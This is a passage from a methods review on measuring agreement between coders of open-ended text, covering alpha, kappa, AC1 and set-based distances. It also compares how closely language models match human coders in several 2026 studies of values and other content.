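For multi-label coding, researchers can treat each category as its own yes-or-no question and calculate alpha for each, as in the privacy example. They can also compare the whole sets of codes that two coders give a text, which requires a measure of how much two sets differ.

Jaccard similarity is the number of codes that both coders assigned divided by the number that at least one of them assigned, and Jaccard distance is 1 minus that similarity. If one coder assigns {honesty, safety} and the other only {honesty}, they share one code out of two, so the similarity and the distance are both 1/2.

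MASI, devised by the computational linguist Rebecca Passonneau, also accounts for how the sets overlap. It multiplies Jaccard similarity by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but each has a code that the other lacks, and by 0 if they share no codes. Here {honesty, safety} contains {honesty}, so the MASI similarity is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the distance is 2/3. The idea is that a coder who stopped early disagrees less than one who saw a different value.

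Krippendorff's own measure for sets, described in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, divides the number of codes that only one coder assigned by the total number of codes the two assigned. For this pair, the result is one out of three.

| Coder A | Coder B | Jaccard | MASI | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {honesty, safety} | {honesty} | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| {honesty, safety} | {honesty, privacy} | 2/3 | 8/9 | 1/2 |
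| {honesty} | {safety} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To calculate alpha, researchers divide the average distance between label sets for the same text by the average distance between randomly paired sets, then subtract the result from 1. (Krippendorff adds up the differences over all texts before scaling them, so long sets count more.) A stricter distance measure such as MASI increases both averages, so alpha may go up or down.

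Some studies report only average Jaccard similarity, which doesn't correct for chance. Suppose two coders assign "truthful" to every text and then each add one other code at random. Their similarity is 1/3 when the added codes differ and 1 when they match, so the average is above 1/3, even though they agree only by chance on how the texts differ. Alpha for the same sets would be close to 0. Jaccard similarity is also undefined (zero divided by zero) when neither coder gives a text any codes. Analysts usually count such texts as perfect matches, which can raise the average a lot if there are many of them.

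Software is no longer much of an obstacle. The R package *mvalpha* (Drake, 2026) implements the extension of alpha to sets from *The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data* (Krippendorff and Craggs, 2016). Another R package, *krippendorffsalpha*, lets users supply their own distance function.

### Kappa, AC1 and the dispute over rare categories

For yes-or-no marks, most coefficients have the same form:

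(raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Alpha and Cohen's kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Alpha pools all the coders' marks. Kappa uses each coder's own rate of yes answers to calculate how often the two would match if they answered at random at those rates. For privacy, each coder said yes 10% of the time, so chance agreement is .1 × .1 + .9 × .9 = .82, and kappa is (.90 − .82)/(1 − .82), or .44, which is almost the same as alpha.

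Alpha and kappa differ when one coder says yes more often than the other. Suppose two coders both say yes to 20 of 100 texts, both say no to 40 and disagree on the other 40. If each coder says yes to 20 of the disputed texts, kappa is .17. If one coder says yes to all 40, giving that coder 60 yeses in total and the other 20, kappa rises to .29. Alpha is .17 in both cases. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa because it can be higher when coders differ systematically in how they use a category. This objection is particularly relevant to a model that over-codes. But alpha does not show over-coding either, because it is calculated without regard to which coder gave which mark, so researchers also have to check which coder said yes when the two disagreed.

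Researchers have long disagreed about how to measure agreement on rare categories. Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, cites work from 1990 on cases where kappa is unduly low although the raters agree almost perfectly. He proposed AC1 as an alternative. AC1 assumes that coders guess on only some texts and treats lopsided marks as a sign that they guessed on few. With two categories, its chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of yeses. For privacy, this is .18 and AC1 is .88.

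Quarfoot and Levine, in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, also find that alpha and several relatives of kappa have limitations when coders use the categories unevenly. They recommend AC2, an extension of AC1, and the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. The privacy and truthfulness examples give these results:

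| Coefficient | Chance agreement, privacy | Score, privacy | Score, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | none | .90 | .90 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | .82 | .45 | .80 |
| Cohen's kappa | .82 | .44 | .80 |
| Brennan-Prediger | .50 | .80 | .80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | .18 | .88 | .80 |

By alpha and kappa, the coders did much worse on privacy than on truthfulness. By AC1 they did better.

The argument for AC1 is that the coders presumably read the 85 texts they both marked no and saw nothing about privacy, so it seems harsh to treat most of that agreement as guesswork. But two coders who each marked 10% of texts at random would agree on about 82% of them, which would give an AC1 of about .78 and an alpha of about 0. Brennan-Prediger rises when a codebook has unused categories, a weakness Hayes and Krippendorff point out in an earlier version of the coefficient. With 90% agreement in single-label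 coding, it is .80 for a codebook of two categories and .89 for one of ten, even if the coders never use the other eight.

Part of the dispute is about what reliability means. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, defends the common view that a reliability coefficient indicates agreement between coders, and accuses him of redefining the term. A score of .45 for coders who match on nine texts out of ten looks absurd as a measure of agreement, but about right as a measure of whether their marks can be trusted to separate texts that mention privacy from texts that don't. For value rationales, that separation is usually what matters, so alpha seems the better default. If researchers also publish the counts of joint yeses, joint noes and splits in each direction, readers can calculate whichever of these coefficients they prefer.

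Scores from different coefficients should not be ranked on one scale without the counts. An AC1 of .88 does not necessarily reflect better coding than an alpha of .45, since the same 100 texts can produce both. This happens outside invented examples too. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* cites a 2018 comparison in which 20 indices gave significantly different results on the same datasets. Even comparing two alphas requires some care if one category is much rarer than the other.

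### Where .800 and .667 come from

According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, Krippendorff usually advises aiming for an alpha of 1, treating data as reliable in most cases if alpha is at least .800, and rejecting data if it is below .667. Alphas in between allow only tentative conclusions. He wants stricter limits where mistakes would have serious consequences, for instance where someone's life may depend on the result.

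An alpha of .800 means that coders disagree a fifth as often as chance would predict. It does not mean that they agree on 80% of the texts or that 80% of the codes are correct. The coders in the truthfulness example agreed on 90% of the texts, and for a category as rare as privacy they would need to agree on more than 96% to reach .800.

The reasons for these particular numbers are fairly weak. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta trace .8 to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is lower. That is a sensible warning for someone who plans to correlate two variables, but it gives little guidance on how good the coding has to be for a table of what people want from AI, or for a list of principles. Krippendorff also assumed that the errors were random. Hayes and Krippendorff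 give a better argument for a high threshold in general, which is that usable data have to be close to perfect agreement, not just better than chance.

Reidsma and Carletta tested what happens when coding errors are not random. They generated 3,000 artificial items with known labels, corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. When the errors were random, the network could disregard them even at very low kappas. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and it looked more accurate than it was because the test labels had the same flaw. If the items' features were only weakly related to their true labels, this could happen at a kappa above .8, and using alpha instead made no marked difference.

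That experiment was about training classifiers, but simple percentages can also be wrong. In the truthfulness example, suppose all ten splits go the same way. One coder finds that 45% of people want truthfulness and the other finds 55%, so they disagree about whether it is a majority, even though alpha is still .80. With the original even splits, both coders report 50%. For privacy, both coders report 10% if the splits are even, although alpha is only .45. If the splits are one-sided, they report 5% and 15%. A researcher who only needs the percentages should worry more about the direction of the splits than about the difference between an alpha of .75 and one of .80.

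Researchers can work out a threshold for a particular task. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, did so for people who timed events in a video of someone moving blocks. They averaged three experts' 300 timings to get a reference, then simulated 4,900 evaluators with different amounts of random and systematic error. They plotted each evaluator's alpha against the percentage error to find the largest error that could occur at any given alpha, and chose a threshold that kept this error within the limit they could accept. That threshold was much stricter than .8. All the real evaluators they then tested had alphas above .9, but the threshold still excluded one for relatively high error.

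The approach used for timings should also work for categories. Researchers could simulate coders who over-code privacy by various amounts and find the amount at which privacy overtakes the next category in the ranking. For some purposes, an alpha well below .8 might be enough.

In practice, many studies adopt the standard cut-offs, which can give small differences too much importance. Marston and colleagues sorted their models into reliable (.80 and above), tentative (.67 to .79) and unreliable. They put one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an alpha of .651 in the tentative group, and a version of Google's Gemma 4 with .664 in the unreliable group, although both were unreliable by their own rule. The error is minor, and it hardly matters which side of .67 either model was on, because the two scores should not be taken as evidence of different quality.

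An alpha of .800 is a reasonable target, and .667 is a reasonable threshold below which to stop and fix the codebook. Reaching either score does not establish that the coding is good enough for a given conclusion. How often human coders of values reach these scores also matters for judging models.

### How precise is an alpha?

Researchers usually check agreement on a sample of texts, and another sample would give a somewhat different alpha. There is no exact formula for how much it would vary, so Hayes and Krippendorff use bootstrapping. Their newspaper example has 239 pairs of ratings. A program draws 239 pairs at random from these, some more than once and others not at all, and recalculates alpha. It does this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

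Their ordinal alpha was .76, with an interval from .71 to .81. They also counted how often the resampled alphas fell below a given minimum, and estimated a probability of about 1% that the true alpha was below .70 and about 95% that it was below .80. The coding was therefore good enough for tentative conclusions, but almost certainly not for a study that requires .80.

Rare categories have much wider intervals. In the earlier example, a rough large-sample calculation gives an interval of about .68 to .92 for truthfulness and about .16 to .73 for privacy. Both estimates use 100 texts, but the one for privacy depends largely on the 15 texts that at least one coder marked. With an interval that wide, privacy's alpha of .45 could reflect nearly useless coding or fairly good coding, so it makes sense to code more texts in which privacy comes up.

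Intervals also help readers avoid overconfident rankings. Marston and colleagues classed 32 model configurations as reliable, with alphas from .807 to .922, but most pairs of these models were not statistically distinguishable.

The interval does not account for the choice of coders, so a second team with different training might well have an alpha outside it. Resampling pairs may also make the interval too narrow when several people rate the same text, because one confusing text affects all of its pairs at once. Resampling whole texts avoids this.

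### Why people and models need separate scores

Alpha accepts any number of coders, but reporting a single figure for a panel of humans and models can be badly misleading. Suppose every coder says yes to about half the texts, so that expected disagreement is about 50%. Two humans disagree on 10% of the texts (an alpha of .80), any two models disagree on 2% (.96), and a human and a model disagree on 20% (.60).

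| Panel | Human-human pairs | Human-model pairs | Model-model pairs | Alpha for the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 humans, 2 models | 1 | 4 | 1 | .69 |
| 2 humans, 8 models | 1 | 16 | 28 | .83 |

Adding six models to the panel raises alpha above .80, though no model agrees with the humans any better than before. Alpha rises because the models agree with each other, and pairs of models now outnumber pairs that include a human.

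Alpha treats all coders as interchangeable, and Krippendorff requires them to work independently and to be freely replaceable by others with common qualifications. A validation study tests whether models and people are interchangeable, so it cannot assume this from the start. It is also doubtful that models are independent coders, because those with similar training may misread a text in the same way. Repeated runs of one model are even less suitable as separate coders, because they measure only what Krippendorff calls stability, a coder's consistency with itself. In Marston and colleagues' study, the reliable models gave each transcript the same code in all seven runs. Counting those runs as seven coders would have greatly raised the measured agreement without adding any information.

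It is better to report agreement among the humans separately from agreement between each model and the humans, as Marston and colleagues did. Their two human coders had an alpha of .938 with each other, and the best model had an alpha of .922 with the final human codes. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a lead researcher had settled the human coders' disagreements before the models were scored. A closer test of whether a model could replace a coder would be to measure its alpha with each person's original codes and compare that with the alpha between the two people.

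Studies also need to report both kinds of agreement for each category. Marston and colleagues found that models with good overall alphas still differed in how well they recognized discrimination or threats to physical safety, and concluded that an overall figure was not enough to decide whether to use a model.

Pooling yes-or-no marks from several categories into one alpha can produce a score well above 0 even when coders agree only by chance. Suppose two coders, without reading anything, each assign truthfulness to a random 90% of texts and privacy to a random 10%. Alpha is about 0 for each category. In the pooled marks, half are yes and half are no, so expected disagreement is about 50%, but the coders disagree only 18% of the time. The pooled alpha is about .64 only because both coders marked truthfulness often and privacy rarely.

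## How closely do language models match human coders of values?

In the most relevant study, a language model agreed with a human coder slightly better than a second human did, though neither pair agreed very well. In other studies of values, agreement between humans ranged from poor to good, depending on the texts and the instructions. When coding values, models have come closest to the human baseline mostly where human coders disagreed a lot with each other.

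### Two people and a model on PRISM

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale compared three sets of codes for the 1,500 PRISM answers. One researcher coded all of them, a language model did the same with the adapted ValueCompass codebook, and a second person coded a 10% sample (about 150 answers). They calculated Cohen's kappa for each category and took a weighted average, because some categories are far more common than others. On the sample, kappa was .49 between the two people and .55 between human and model. On the full set, kappa between human and model was .51.

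The researchers reasonably call this moderate agreement. All three figures are well below .667, which Krippendorff treats as the minimum for alpha, a measure usually close to kappa.

If each answer has a correct code, a model may be more accurate than a kappa of .55 with a human coder suggests, because the human also makes mistakes. Suppose that half of the answers express a certain value and that all coders, including the model, make their mistakes independently. Two people who are each right 85% of the time will then agree on 74.5% of the answers, which gives a kappa of .49. A model with a kappa of .55 against one of them would have to be right about 89% of the time, more often than either person. Even a perfect model would only reach .70. However, it is a large assumption that answers about values have correct codes.

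The assumption of independent mistakes is also doubtful, because the first coder did her full pass through the data after seeing the model's codes. Her first reading and free labelling came before any model was involved, and nobody revised the model's codes afterwards. She noticed that the model's output had probably made her more alert to "obedient", the category for following rules and doing as told. Only 85 answers are marked in that category, so this alone could hardly have moved the average. She may have missed other influences, since people are not very good at noticing what has influenced them.

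The second coder did not see the model's output, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the agreement of .49 between the two human coders as a cleaner check. It is a cleaner check on the first coder's work, but it does not measure how well the model matches someone who has not seen its answers. They could have measured that by calculating kappa between the second coder and the model from the existing data, but they report only one human–model figure for the sample, presumably for the first coder.

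If exposure shifted the first coder towards the model's reading of some categories, it would have raised her agreement with the model and lowered her agreement with the second coder. The gap between .55 and .49 is small enough that this could explain all of it. The researchers give no confidence intervals, and with only about 150 answers in the sample, chance could also explain the gap.

The average also describes the common categories much better than the rare ones. The first coder gave 4,702 marks, about three per answer, and 45% of them fall in just five categories: truthfulness, kindness and support, politeness, usefulness, and keeping people safe. In a random sample of 150 answers, only 15 of the 51 categories would be likely to come up ten times or more, and privacy would come up about four times. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale do not say exactly how they weighted the categories, but if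 they did it by frequency, privacy had almost no effect on the result. Either way, the .55 doesn't show whether a model can find requests for privacy.

### Why the two people disagreed

The .49 measures agreement between two particular coders, and a better-prepared pair might have agreed considerably more. The first coder writes that she had never coded open-ended answers before. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think the two disagreed mostly because each interpreted certain categories consistently but differently from the other, and they expect that developing the codebook together and discussing cases would have helped.

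The two categories the researchers single out are easy to read in different ways. "Helpful, friendship and love" means providing support and acting in a kind or caring way, while "utility" means solving human problems effectively. In describing their results, the researchers list requests for the AI simply to be "helpful" under both, so it is unclear where a coder should put them. "Customisation" includes AI that adapts to the setting, AI that learns about its user, and people's personal preferences, such as one participant's wish for Gen Z slang. The survey question invited participants to say how the AI should behave differently in professional work and storytelling, so a coder has to decide whether everyone who did so wants customisation.

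Other categories seem to overlap just as much. The researchers used both "prudent" and "interpretability" for requests that the AI admit uncertainty, and they also discuss such requests under truthfulness. A coder who stops at the first suitable category will disagree with one who assigns every category that fits, even if both understand the answer the same way.

The model seems to have over-coded. It assigned categories more freely than the first human coder, so its counts were systematically higher, although nine of the ten most frequent categories were the same in both sets. Over-coding alone can produce a kappa in this range. If a person finds a value in 10 of 100 answers, and a model finds it in the same 10 and in 10 more, kappa is .62. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale do not publish the model's counts by category, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from over-coding. The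 percentages they report for what people want come from the human coder, so the model's over-coding did not inflate them.

The wording of a prompt can easily encourage over-coding. The paper's appendix includes a second prompt, besides the one the researchers say they used. It tells the model to give a value a 0, the mark for mixed or unclear statements, if the answer does not mention that value, but a few lines later it says to mark the same case "N/A". A coder who followed the first instruction would score all 51 values in every answer.

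The model was much less useful for building the codebook than for applying it. In the failed attempt described earlier, the researchers gave it tools to maintain its own list of categories as it read. They suggest that the decline in quality may be related to model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when developers train models on other models' output. This explanation is speculative because nobody was training the model here, although it did have to keep working from its own earlier categories. The researchers add that others have had more success with inductive coding when people supervised the model closely or combined it with other methods.

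The paper does not name the model that did the coding, so readers cannot repeat the comparison exactly or tell how far it was from the best models available.

### Twelve interviews and six experts

*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) gave models a harder task. It used interviews with 12 people in China about their hopes, anxieties, aspirations and the social issues facing their families. Each interview lasted about two hours, and expert translators put it into English. Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, picked the most prominent values in each interview from a list of 58. The researchers mapped these to Schwartz's ten values and chose the top three by majority vote.

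The experts' alpha was only .389, even with two hours of material on each person. More text probably helps less than one might expect, because a long interview contains evidence for most of the ten values, and the coder has to judge which matter most to someone who rarely names any.

The researchers then asked four open models to rank the ten values for each interview. They tested each model with four versions of the prompt and gave it the transcript either whole or in pieces of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), for eight set-ups per model. For the human baseline, they compared each expert with the combined judgement of the other five.

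The study reports three measures, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the coder and the reference each list three values, F1 is the percentage of the reference values that the coder also names. Jaccard similarity penalizes mismatches more heavily. Rank-biased overlap also depends on the order of the values and gives most weight to the top of the list. The last row of the table, which is not from the study, shows the average score a coder would get by picking three of the ten values at random.

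| Coder | F1 | Jaccard | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.2 | 44.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 56.6 | 44.0 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 52.1 | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 50.3 | 38.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 24.9 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Random choice | 30.0 | 20.1 | not calculated |

On average, an expert named about 1.75 of the three values that the other experts settled on. Qwen3, the best model, named about 1.7, and random choice would give 0.9. Qwen3 was therefore almost as good as an expert at finding the main values, though neither scored high. DeepSeek did worse than random choice, possibly because it sometimes produced degenerate output. When that happened, the researchers reran it with a different random seed.

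Random choice is also a fairly easy standard to beat. The interviewees all lived in China and answered questions on the same themes, so some values may have been in the top three for most of them. A coder who gave the same three common values every time, without reading anything, might have scored well above 30. Kostina and colleagues do not report that baseline.

The difference between 56.6 and 58.2 also deserves little weight because there were only 12 interviews, so a few unusual ones can change an average, and the scores had standard deviations of more than 20 points. Most of the models' spread probably comes from differences between the interviews. The researchers attribute it to the different prompts, but the average F1 for the eight set-ups ranges only from 41 to 49. The standard of comparison also differed slightly, because the models were compared with the combined judgement of six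 experts and each expert with that of five.

The gap in ranking is much larger. Experts had a rank-biased overlap of 52.0, against 37.1 for the best model. This matters because, in Schwartz's theory, people differ mainly in how they rank the values.

The researchers merged the rankings of every group of three models, which raised F1 by 8 to 10 points above the average of the single models, including DeepSeek. The four models average about 46, so a gain of 9.5 points brings the groups to about 55.5, slightly below Qwen3 alone. For ranking, the groups scored higher than Qwen3, at about 41 against 37, but still well below the experts.

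Prompting the models to follow the experts' procedure, working up from the 58 detailed values to the ten broad ones, did not help either. This prompt scored about the same as the basic prompt with the whole transcript (46.1 against 46.7) and worse with the transcript in pieces (41.3 against 47.5). A prompt that included a short profile of the interviewee gave the best results, scoring 49.0 with the whole transcript. The experts presumably already had such background knowledge.

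All four models also assigned security more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may be biased or that the experts may have overlooked something.

### Consistency is not agreement with people

The same study also reports alphas for how far each model agreed with itself across different prompts. Qwen3 had an alpha of .548, Llama .540, Mistral .393 and DeepSeek .128. Three of these are higher than the experts' .389, but they don't measure agreement between the models and the experts, for which Kostina and colleagues do not report an alpha.

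The researchers also examined whether the models were unsure about the same values as the experts. For each value in each interview, they measured how much a model's answers varied across prompts and how much the experts' answers varied from person to person. The median standard deviation was .252 for the experts, .147 for Llama, .202 for Qwen3, .254 for DeepSeek and .280 for Mistral. The researchers interpret the low figures for Llama and Qwen3 as systematic overconfidence.

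That may be right, but the evidence is fairly weak. The confidence intervals for both models overlap with the experts' interval, which runs from .155 to .338. The comparison also pits one model with eight set-ups against six people with different training. One expert answering the same question in eight wordings might not have varied much either.

Where a model's answers vary matters more than how much they vary. If they varied exactly where experts disagreed, researchers could use the variation to decide which texts need a human reader. The correlation between model variation and expert disagreement was .457 for Qwen3 and between .309 and .379 for the others. DeepSeek varied about as much as the experts did, but on the wrong values, and its answers were mostly poor. A researcher who got the same answer from Llama across several prompts would have learned little about whether experts would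 agree with it.

### Model-written advice with stricter definitions

People can agree much better than this about Schwartz values. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), Rakshit, Zhang and Shen study whether language models act on the values they profess. They had models give advice on everyday dilemmas and used a tool called ValueJudge to identify the values in that advice. GPT-4.1-mini first lists which of the ten values are present, and GPT-4.1 then decides whether the advice favours acting on each value, opposes it or stays neutral.

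Two people independently coded 240 pieces of advice. Their kappa was .81 when they had to agree on both the presence and direction of a value. For presence alone, the researchers report .75 in the main text and .81 in an appendix. ValueJudge had a kappa of about .62 with human codes. The researchers report using 240 examples for this comparison in the main text, but 160 in the appendix, drawn from the responses to 50 dilemmas.

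The model was clearly behind the human baseline, and the true gap may be larger than reported. The two people had coded each test text together and agreed on an answer, which removes some individual mistakes and should make their codes easier to match than one person's. The researchers had also revised the definitions of the ten values over several rounds of comparing the annotators' codes with the model's. If they used the test texts for those revisions, .62 is too high an estimate for new texts.

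Rakshit and colleagues call .62 "substantial" agreement, while Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call .55 "moderate". On the scale researchers commonly use for these labels, the boundary between the two is .60. Both figures would fall below Krippendorff's minimum if they were alphas.

The definitions probably explain part of the high human baseline. Most categories in the PRISM codebook have a one-line definition, while ValueJudge's definitions also list what a coder should leave out. Benevolence, for example, applies only if the advice clearly prioritizes the welfare of a particular person close to the user, and general kindness or polite wording does not count. Under a further test in the prompt, a value counts only if removing it would change the recommendation. This test leaves coders fewer borderline cases to settle by instinct, but it also excludes real, secondary values.

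The texts were also easier to code. A language model wrote the advice after the researchers gave it the definitions of the ten values, so its wording is likely to be closer to the codebook than that of a survey participant who has never heard of Schwartz and writes "just give me the facts".

Another check in the same study suggests how much this matters. To create more dilemmas, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite existing ones so that each emphasized a certain value without naming it. Two trained annotators then judged 202 of the results, and their kappa on whether the text was appropriate to the intended value was .53. Judging whether a given value fits is a different task from picking values out of ten, but the result is much closer to the PRISM baseline than to .81, and here too people had to infer the value.

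### Three models and 5,846 pairs of reasons

Some researchers use several models as coders and count only what a majority of them finds. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) applied this method on a large scale to reasons for literary preferences. The reasons came from an experiment in which 14 language models compared two versions of the same short story, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and one by an AI. The models chose the version that better matched a given style, such as science fiction or Cockney, and briefly explained why. They did this once with the authors correctly labeled and once with the labels swapped.

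These explanations resemble the reasons annotators give when comparing two chatbot responses, but no person wrote them. They are also about style, so the study is only indirectly relevant to coding human values.

Each pair is the two explanations one model gave for the same two texts under opposite labels. Fourteen judges, fourteen AI authors and thirty styles make 5,880 pairs, of which 5,846 were usable. Three language models coded the explanations for six criteria: following a formal rule, choice of words and sounds, naturalness of voice, clarity, originality, and fit with the genre. An explanation could be coded for several criteria. For each criterion, the coders also recorded which text it favoured.

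The analysis measured how often an argument changed sides when only the labels changed. Arguments about formal rules did so in 30.1% of the 1,204 pairs where both explanations used that criterion, compared with 9.0% for arguments about clarity. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction vocabulary when the labels were correct, but dismissed it as excessive when it was labeled as written by an AI.

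Haverals and Martin counted a change only if at least two of the three coders agreed on the criterion and its direction in both explanations. This protects against the quirks of a single model, but it cannot replace a measure of agreement, because three coders always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question, even if all three are guessing. The main text gives no agreement coefficient or human baseline for the coding and refers readers to the supplement for the reliability checks.

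The main text contains another kind of evidence that the codes are not noise. When a judge changed its choice after the labels were swapped, at least one criterion changed sides in 96% of pairs, compared with about 1% when the choice stayed the same. Coders who marked directions at random could not have produced this difference.

However, the pattern mostly supports the coding of direction. People normally praise the text they have just chosen when they explain their choice, so a coder could get the direction right by noticing which version they chose. The coder could still confuse "naturalness of voice" with "fit with the genre" throughout, and the 96% would hardly change. Researchers studying values would then know reliably which response a person preferred, but not whether they preferred it for its honesty or its tone.

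### A task with plainer categories

Models do much better on coding tasks that require less interpretation. In Marston and colleagues' humanitarian benchmark, the two human coders had an alpha of .938 and the best model had .922. None of the value studies found agreement close to these levels, for people or for models.

Part of the difference between the models' scores may be due to progress, since the two kinds of study used different models and the benchmark included some newer ones. But progress in models can't explain why human coders agreed much more about needs in a refugee camp (alpha = .938) than about the main values in an interview (alpha = .389). That gap suggests that needs are easier to code than values. Interviewees usually say what they need, but coders often have to infer their values from what they complain about or take for granted.

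The benchmark's interviews were also synthetic. Such texts are likely to state a need more clearly than a tired or frightened person would, so real interviews might lower the scores of both people and models. The models' results were already uneven for discrimination and threats to physical safety, which arguably require more interpretation than most needs.

A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can code values, but it does show that the model can follow a codebook, read a long transcript and format its answers correctly. If the same model's value codes then differ from those of human coders, the cause is less likely to be clerical errors than unclear categories, ambiguous texts or a different interpretation of what people meant.

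### The scores side by side

Very little of this evidence concerns value rationales in the strict sense. Of the studies compared here, only Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's uses people's own explanations of what they want from AI, and it reports kappa. None reports Krippendorff's alpha between a model and human coders on such texts. Kostina and colleagues report alpha for the experts but overlap scores for the models. Marston and colleagues report alpha for both but did not study values.

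The models are also ageing. Kostina and colleagues tested fairly small open models, compressed to fit the available hardware, and left commercial models for later work. ValueJudge uses GPT-4.1, and OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-5.4, which appears in the humanitarian benchmark. Newer models may well rank values better or follow ValueJudge's definitions more closely. It is less clear that they would score much higher on PRISM, where two people using the same codebook reached only .49.

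The scores in the table use different coefficients and should be compared within a row, not between rows.

| Study | Texts | Codebook | Human baseline | Model against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | 1,500 PRISM answers | 51 categories, adapted from ValueCompass | Weighted kappa .49 (10% sample) | Weighted kappa .55 on the same sample, .51 on all answers; model not named |
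| Kostina and colleagues | 12 two-hour interviews | Top three of Schwartz's ten values | Alpha .389; F1 58.2; rank-biased overlap 52.0 | F1 24.9 to 56.6; rank-biased overlap 17.9 to 37.1; no alpha with experts |
| Rakshit and colleagues | Model-written advice; 240 or 160 texts | Schwartz's ten values, with direction | Kappa .75 or .81 for presence, .81 with direction | Kappa about .62 (GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1) |
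| Haverals and Martin | 5,846 pairs of model-written reasons | Six literary criteria, with direction | None in the main text | None in the main text; majority of three models |
| Marston and colleagues | 150 synthetic interviews | Humanitarian needs | Alpha .938 | Alpha up to .922; 32 of 46 configurations above .80 |

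## When a model and a human coder disagree, who is right?

Neither is right by default. In one 2026 study, an expert who did not know who had coded what preferred the models' coding almost as often as the human coding, even though the models agreed with the human coders much less than the human coders agreed with each other. In another, people and models tended to disagree about the same texts, which suggests that unclear texts or rules are as likely a cause as bad coders.

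Most validation studies treat the human codes as an answer key and count every departure from them as a model error. This was reasonable when automated coding meant counting keywords, because reading a sentence is nearly always a better way to understand it than counting its words. But researchers often know little about how good the human codes are. *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* examined 956 articles in four leading psychology journals. Of these, 21% used open-ended data coded by people, and only about a third of those gave enough detail for readers to repeat the coding or judge its validity.

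Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, point out that a disagreement has three possible explanations: the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow both answers. Agreement coefficients can't distinguish between them. If a person codes "Don't lecture me, just give me the facts" as autonomy and a model codes it as truthfulness, the coefficient drops by the same amount whichever explanation is correct.

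### 855 blind comparisons

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had people and models code 2,560 messages from an AI platform for schoolteachers. The codebook has 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Tiered Scaffolding" (support at different levels for different students), and each message could receive more than one. The three human coders had some background in education and did three rounds of practice and discussion before coding alone. Five models then received the same codebook, with definitions the human coders had written.

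On about 285 messages coded by more than one person, the average Jaccard similarity was .52 between two people and .30 between a person and a model. No model scored above .34. By the usual standard of agreement with human coders, the models were clearly worse than people.

The researchers then asked a former schoolteacher with a doctorate in education, who had taken no part in the coding, to compare pairs of code sets for the same message without knowing where either came from. The expert could prefer one set, call both adequate or call neither adequate. Of the 855 pairs, 555 compared a person with a model, 210 compared two models, 85 compared two people and the other five covered rare codes. The expert preferred one set in 515 of the human–model pairs, choosing the human set 265 times (51.5%) and the model set 250 times (48.5%). The 95% confidence interval for the human share is 47.0% to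 55.9%, so a modest advantage for either side is still possible.

The two results are compatible because Jaccard similarity measures how similar two sets are, not whether either is good. Coders who discuss borderline cases together settle on conventions, and following those conventions raises agreement whether or not an outsider would find them sensible. The models had the written definitions but had not been part of those discussions.

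The even split is also an average over very different models.

| Model | Decisive comparisons with people | Share won by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 102 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 102 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 106 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 103 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 102 | 37.3% |

The top three models together won 171 of 310 comparisons (55%), and the other two won 79 of 205 (39%). With a different selection of models, the headline result could easily have been that the expert preferred the models, or that the expert preferred the human coders.

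To rank all eight coders on one scale, Liu and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which is similar to the rating systems used in chess. It gives each coder a score, and the gap between two scores determines how often one should beat the other:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Claude Opus ranked first with a score of .351, and the best human coder was second with .288. This is practically a tie, since the expert should prefer Opus in about 52% of comparisons between the two. Gemini Flash and GPT-5.5 ranked above the other two human coders. GPT-4o came last with −.524, so the expert should prefer Opus to it about 71% of the time. GPT-4o ranked below Haiku, even though Haiku lost to people slightly more often, because the ranking also counts comparisons between models.

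One expert made all these judgements, and another might have sided with the human coders more often. The expert may also have tended to prefer sets with more codes. The three best models assigned between 1.64 and 2.10 codes per message and the human coders 1.52, while GPT-4o left 40.7% of messages without any code. The texts were requests for help with teaching. It is usually easier to tell whether a teacher wants help with grading than which value lies behind a complaint about lecturing, so the even split may not hold for value rationales.

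### Where the expert preferred each side

Liu and colleagues also counted how often the expert preferred the set that contained a disputed code, meaning a code that appears in only one of the two sets.

| Disputed code | Preferred when a model had applied it | Preferred when a person had applied it |
|---|---|---|
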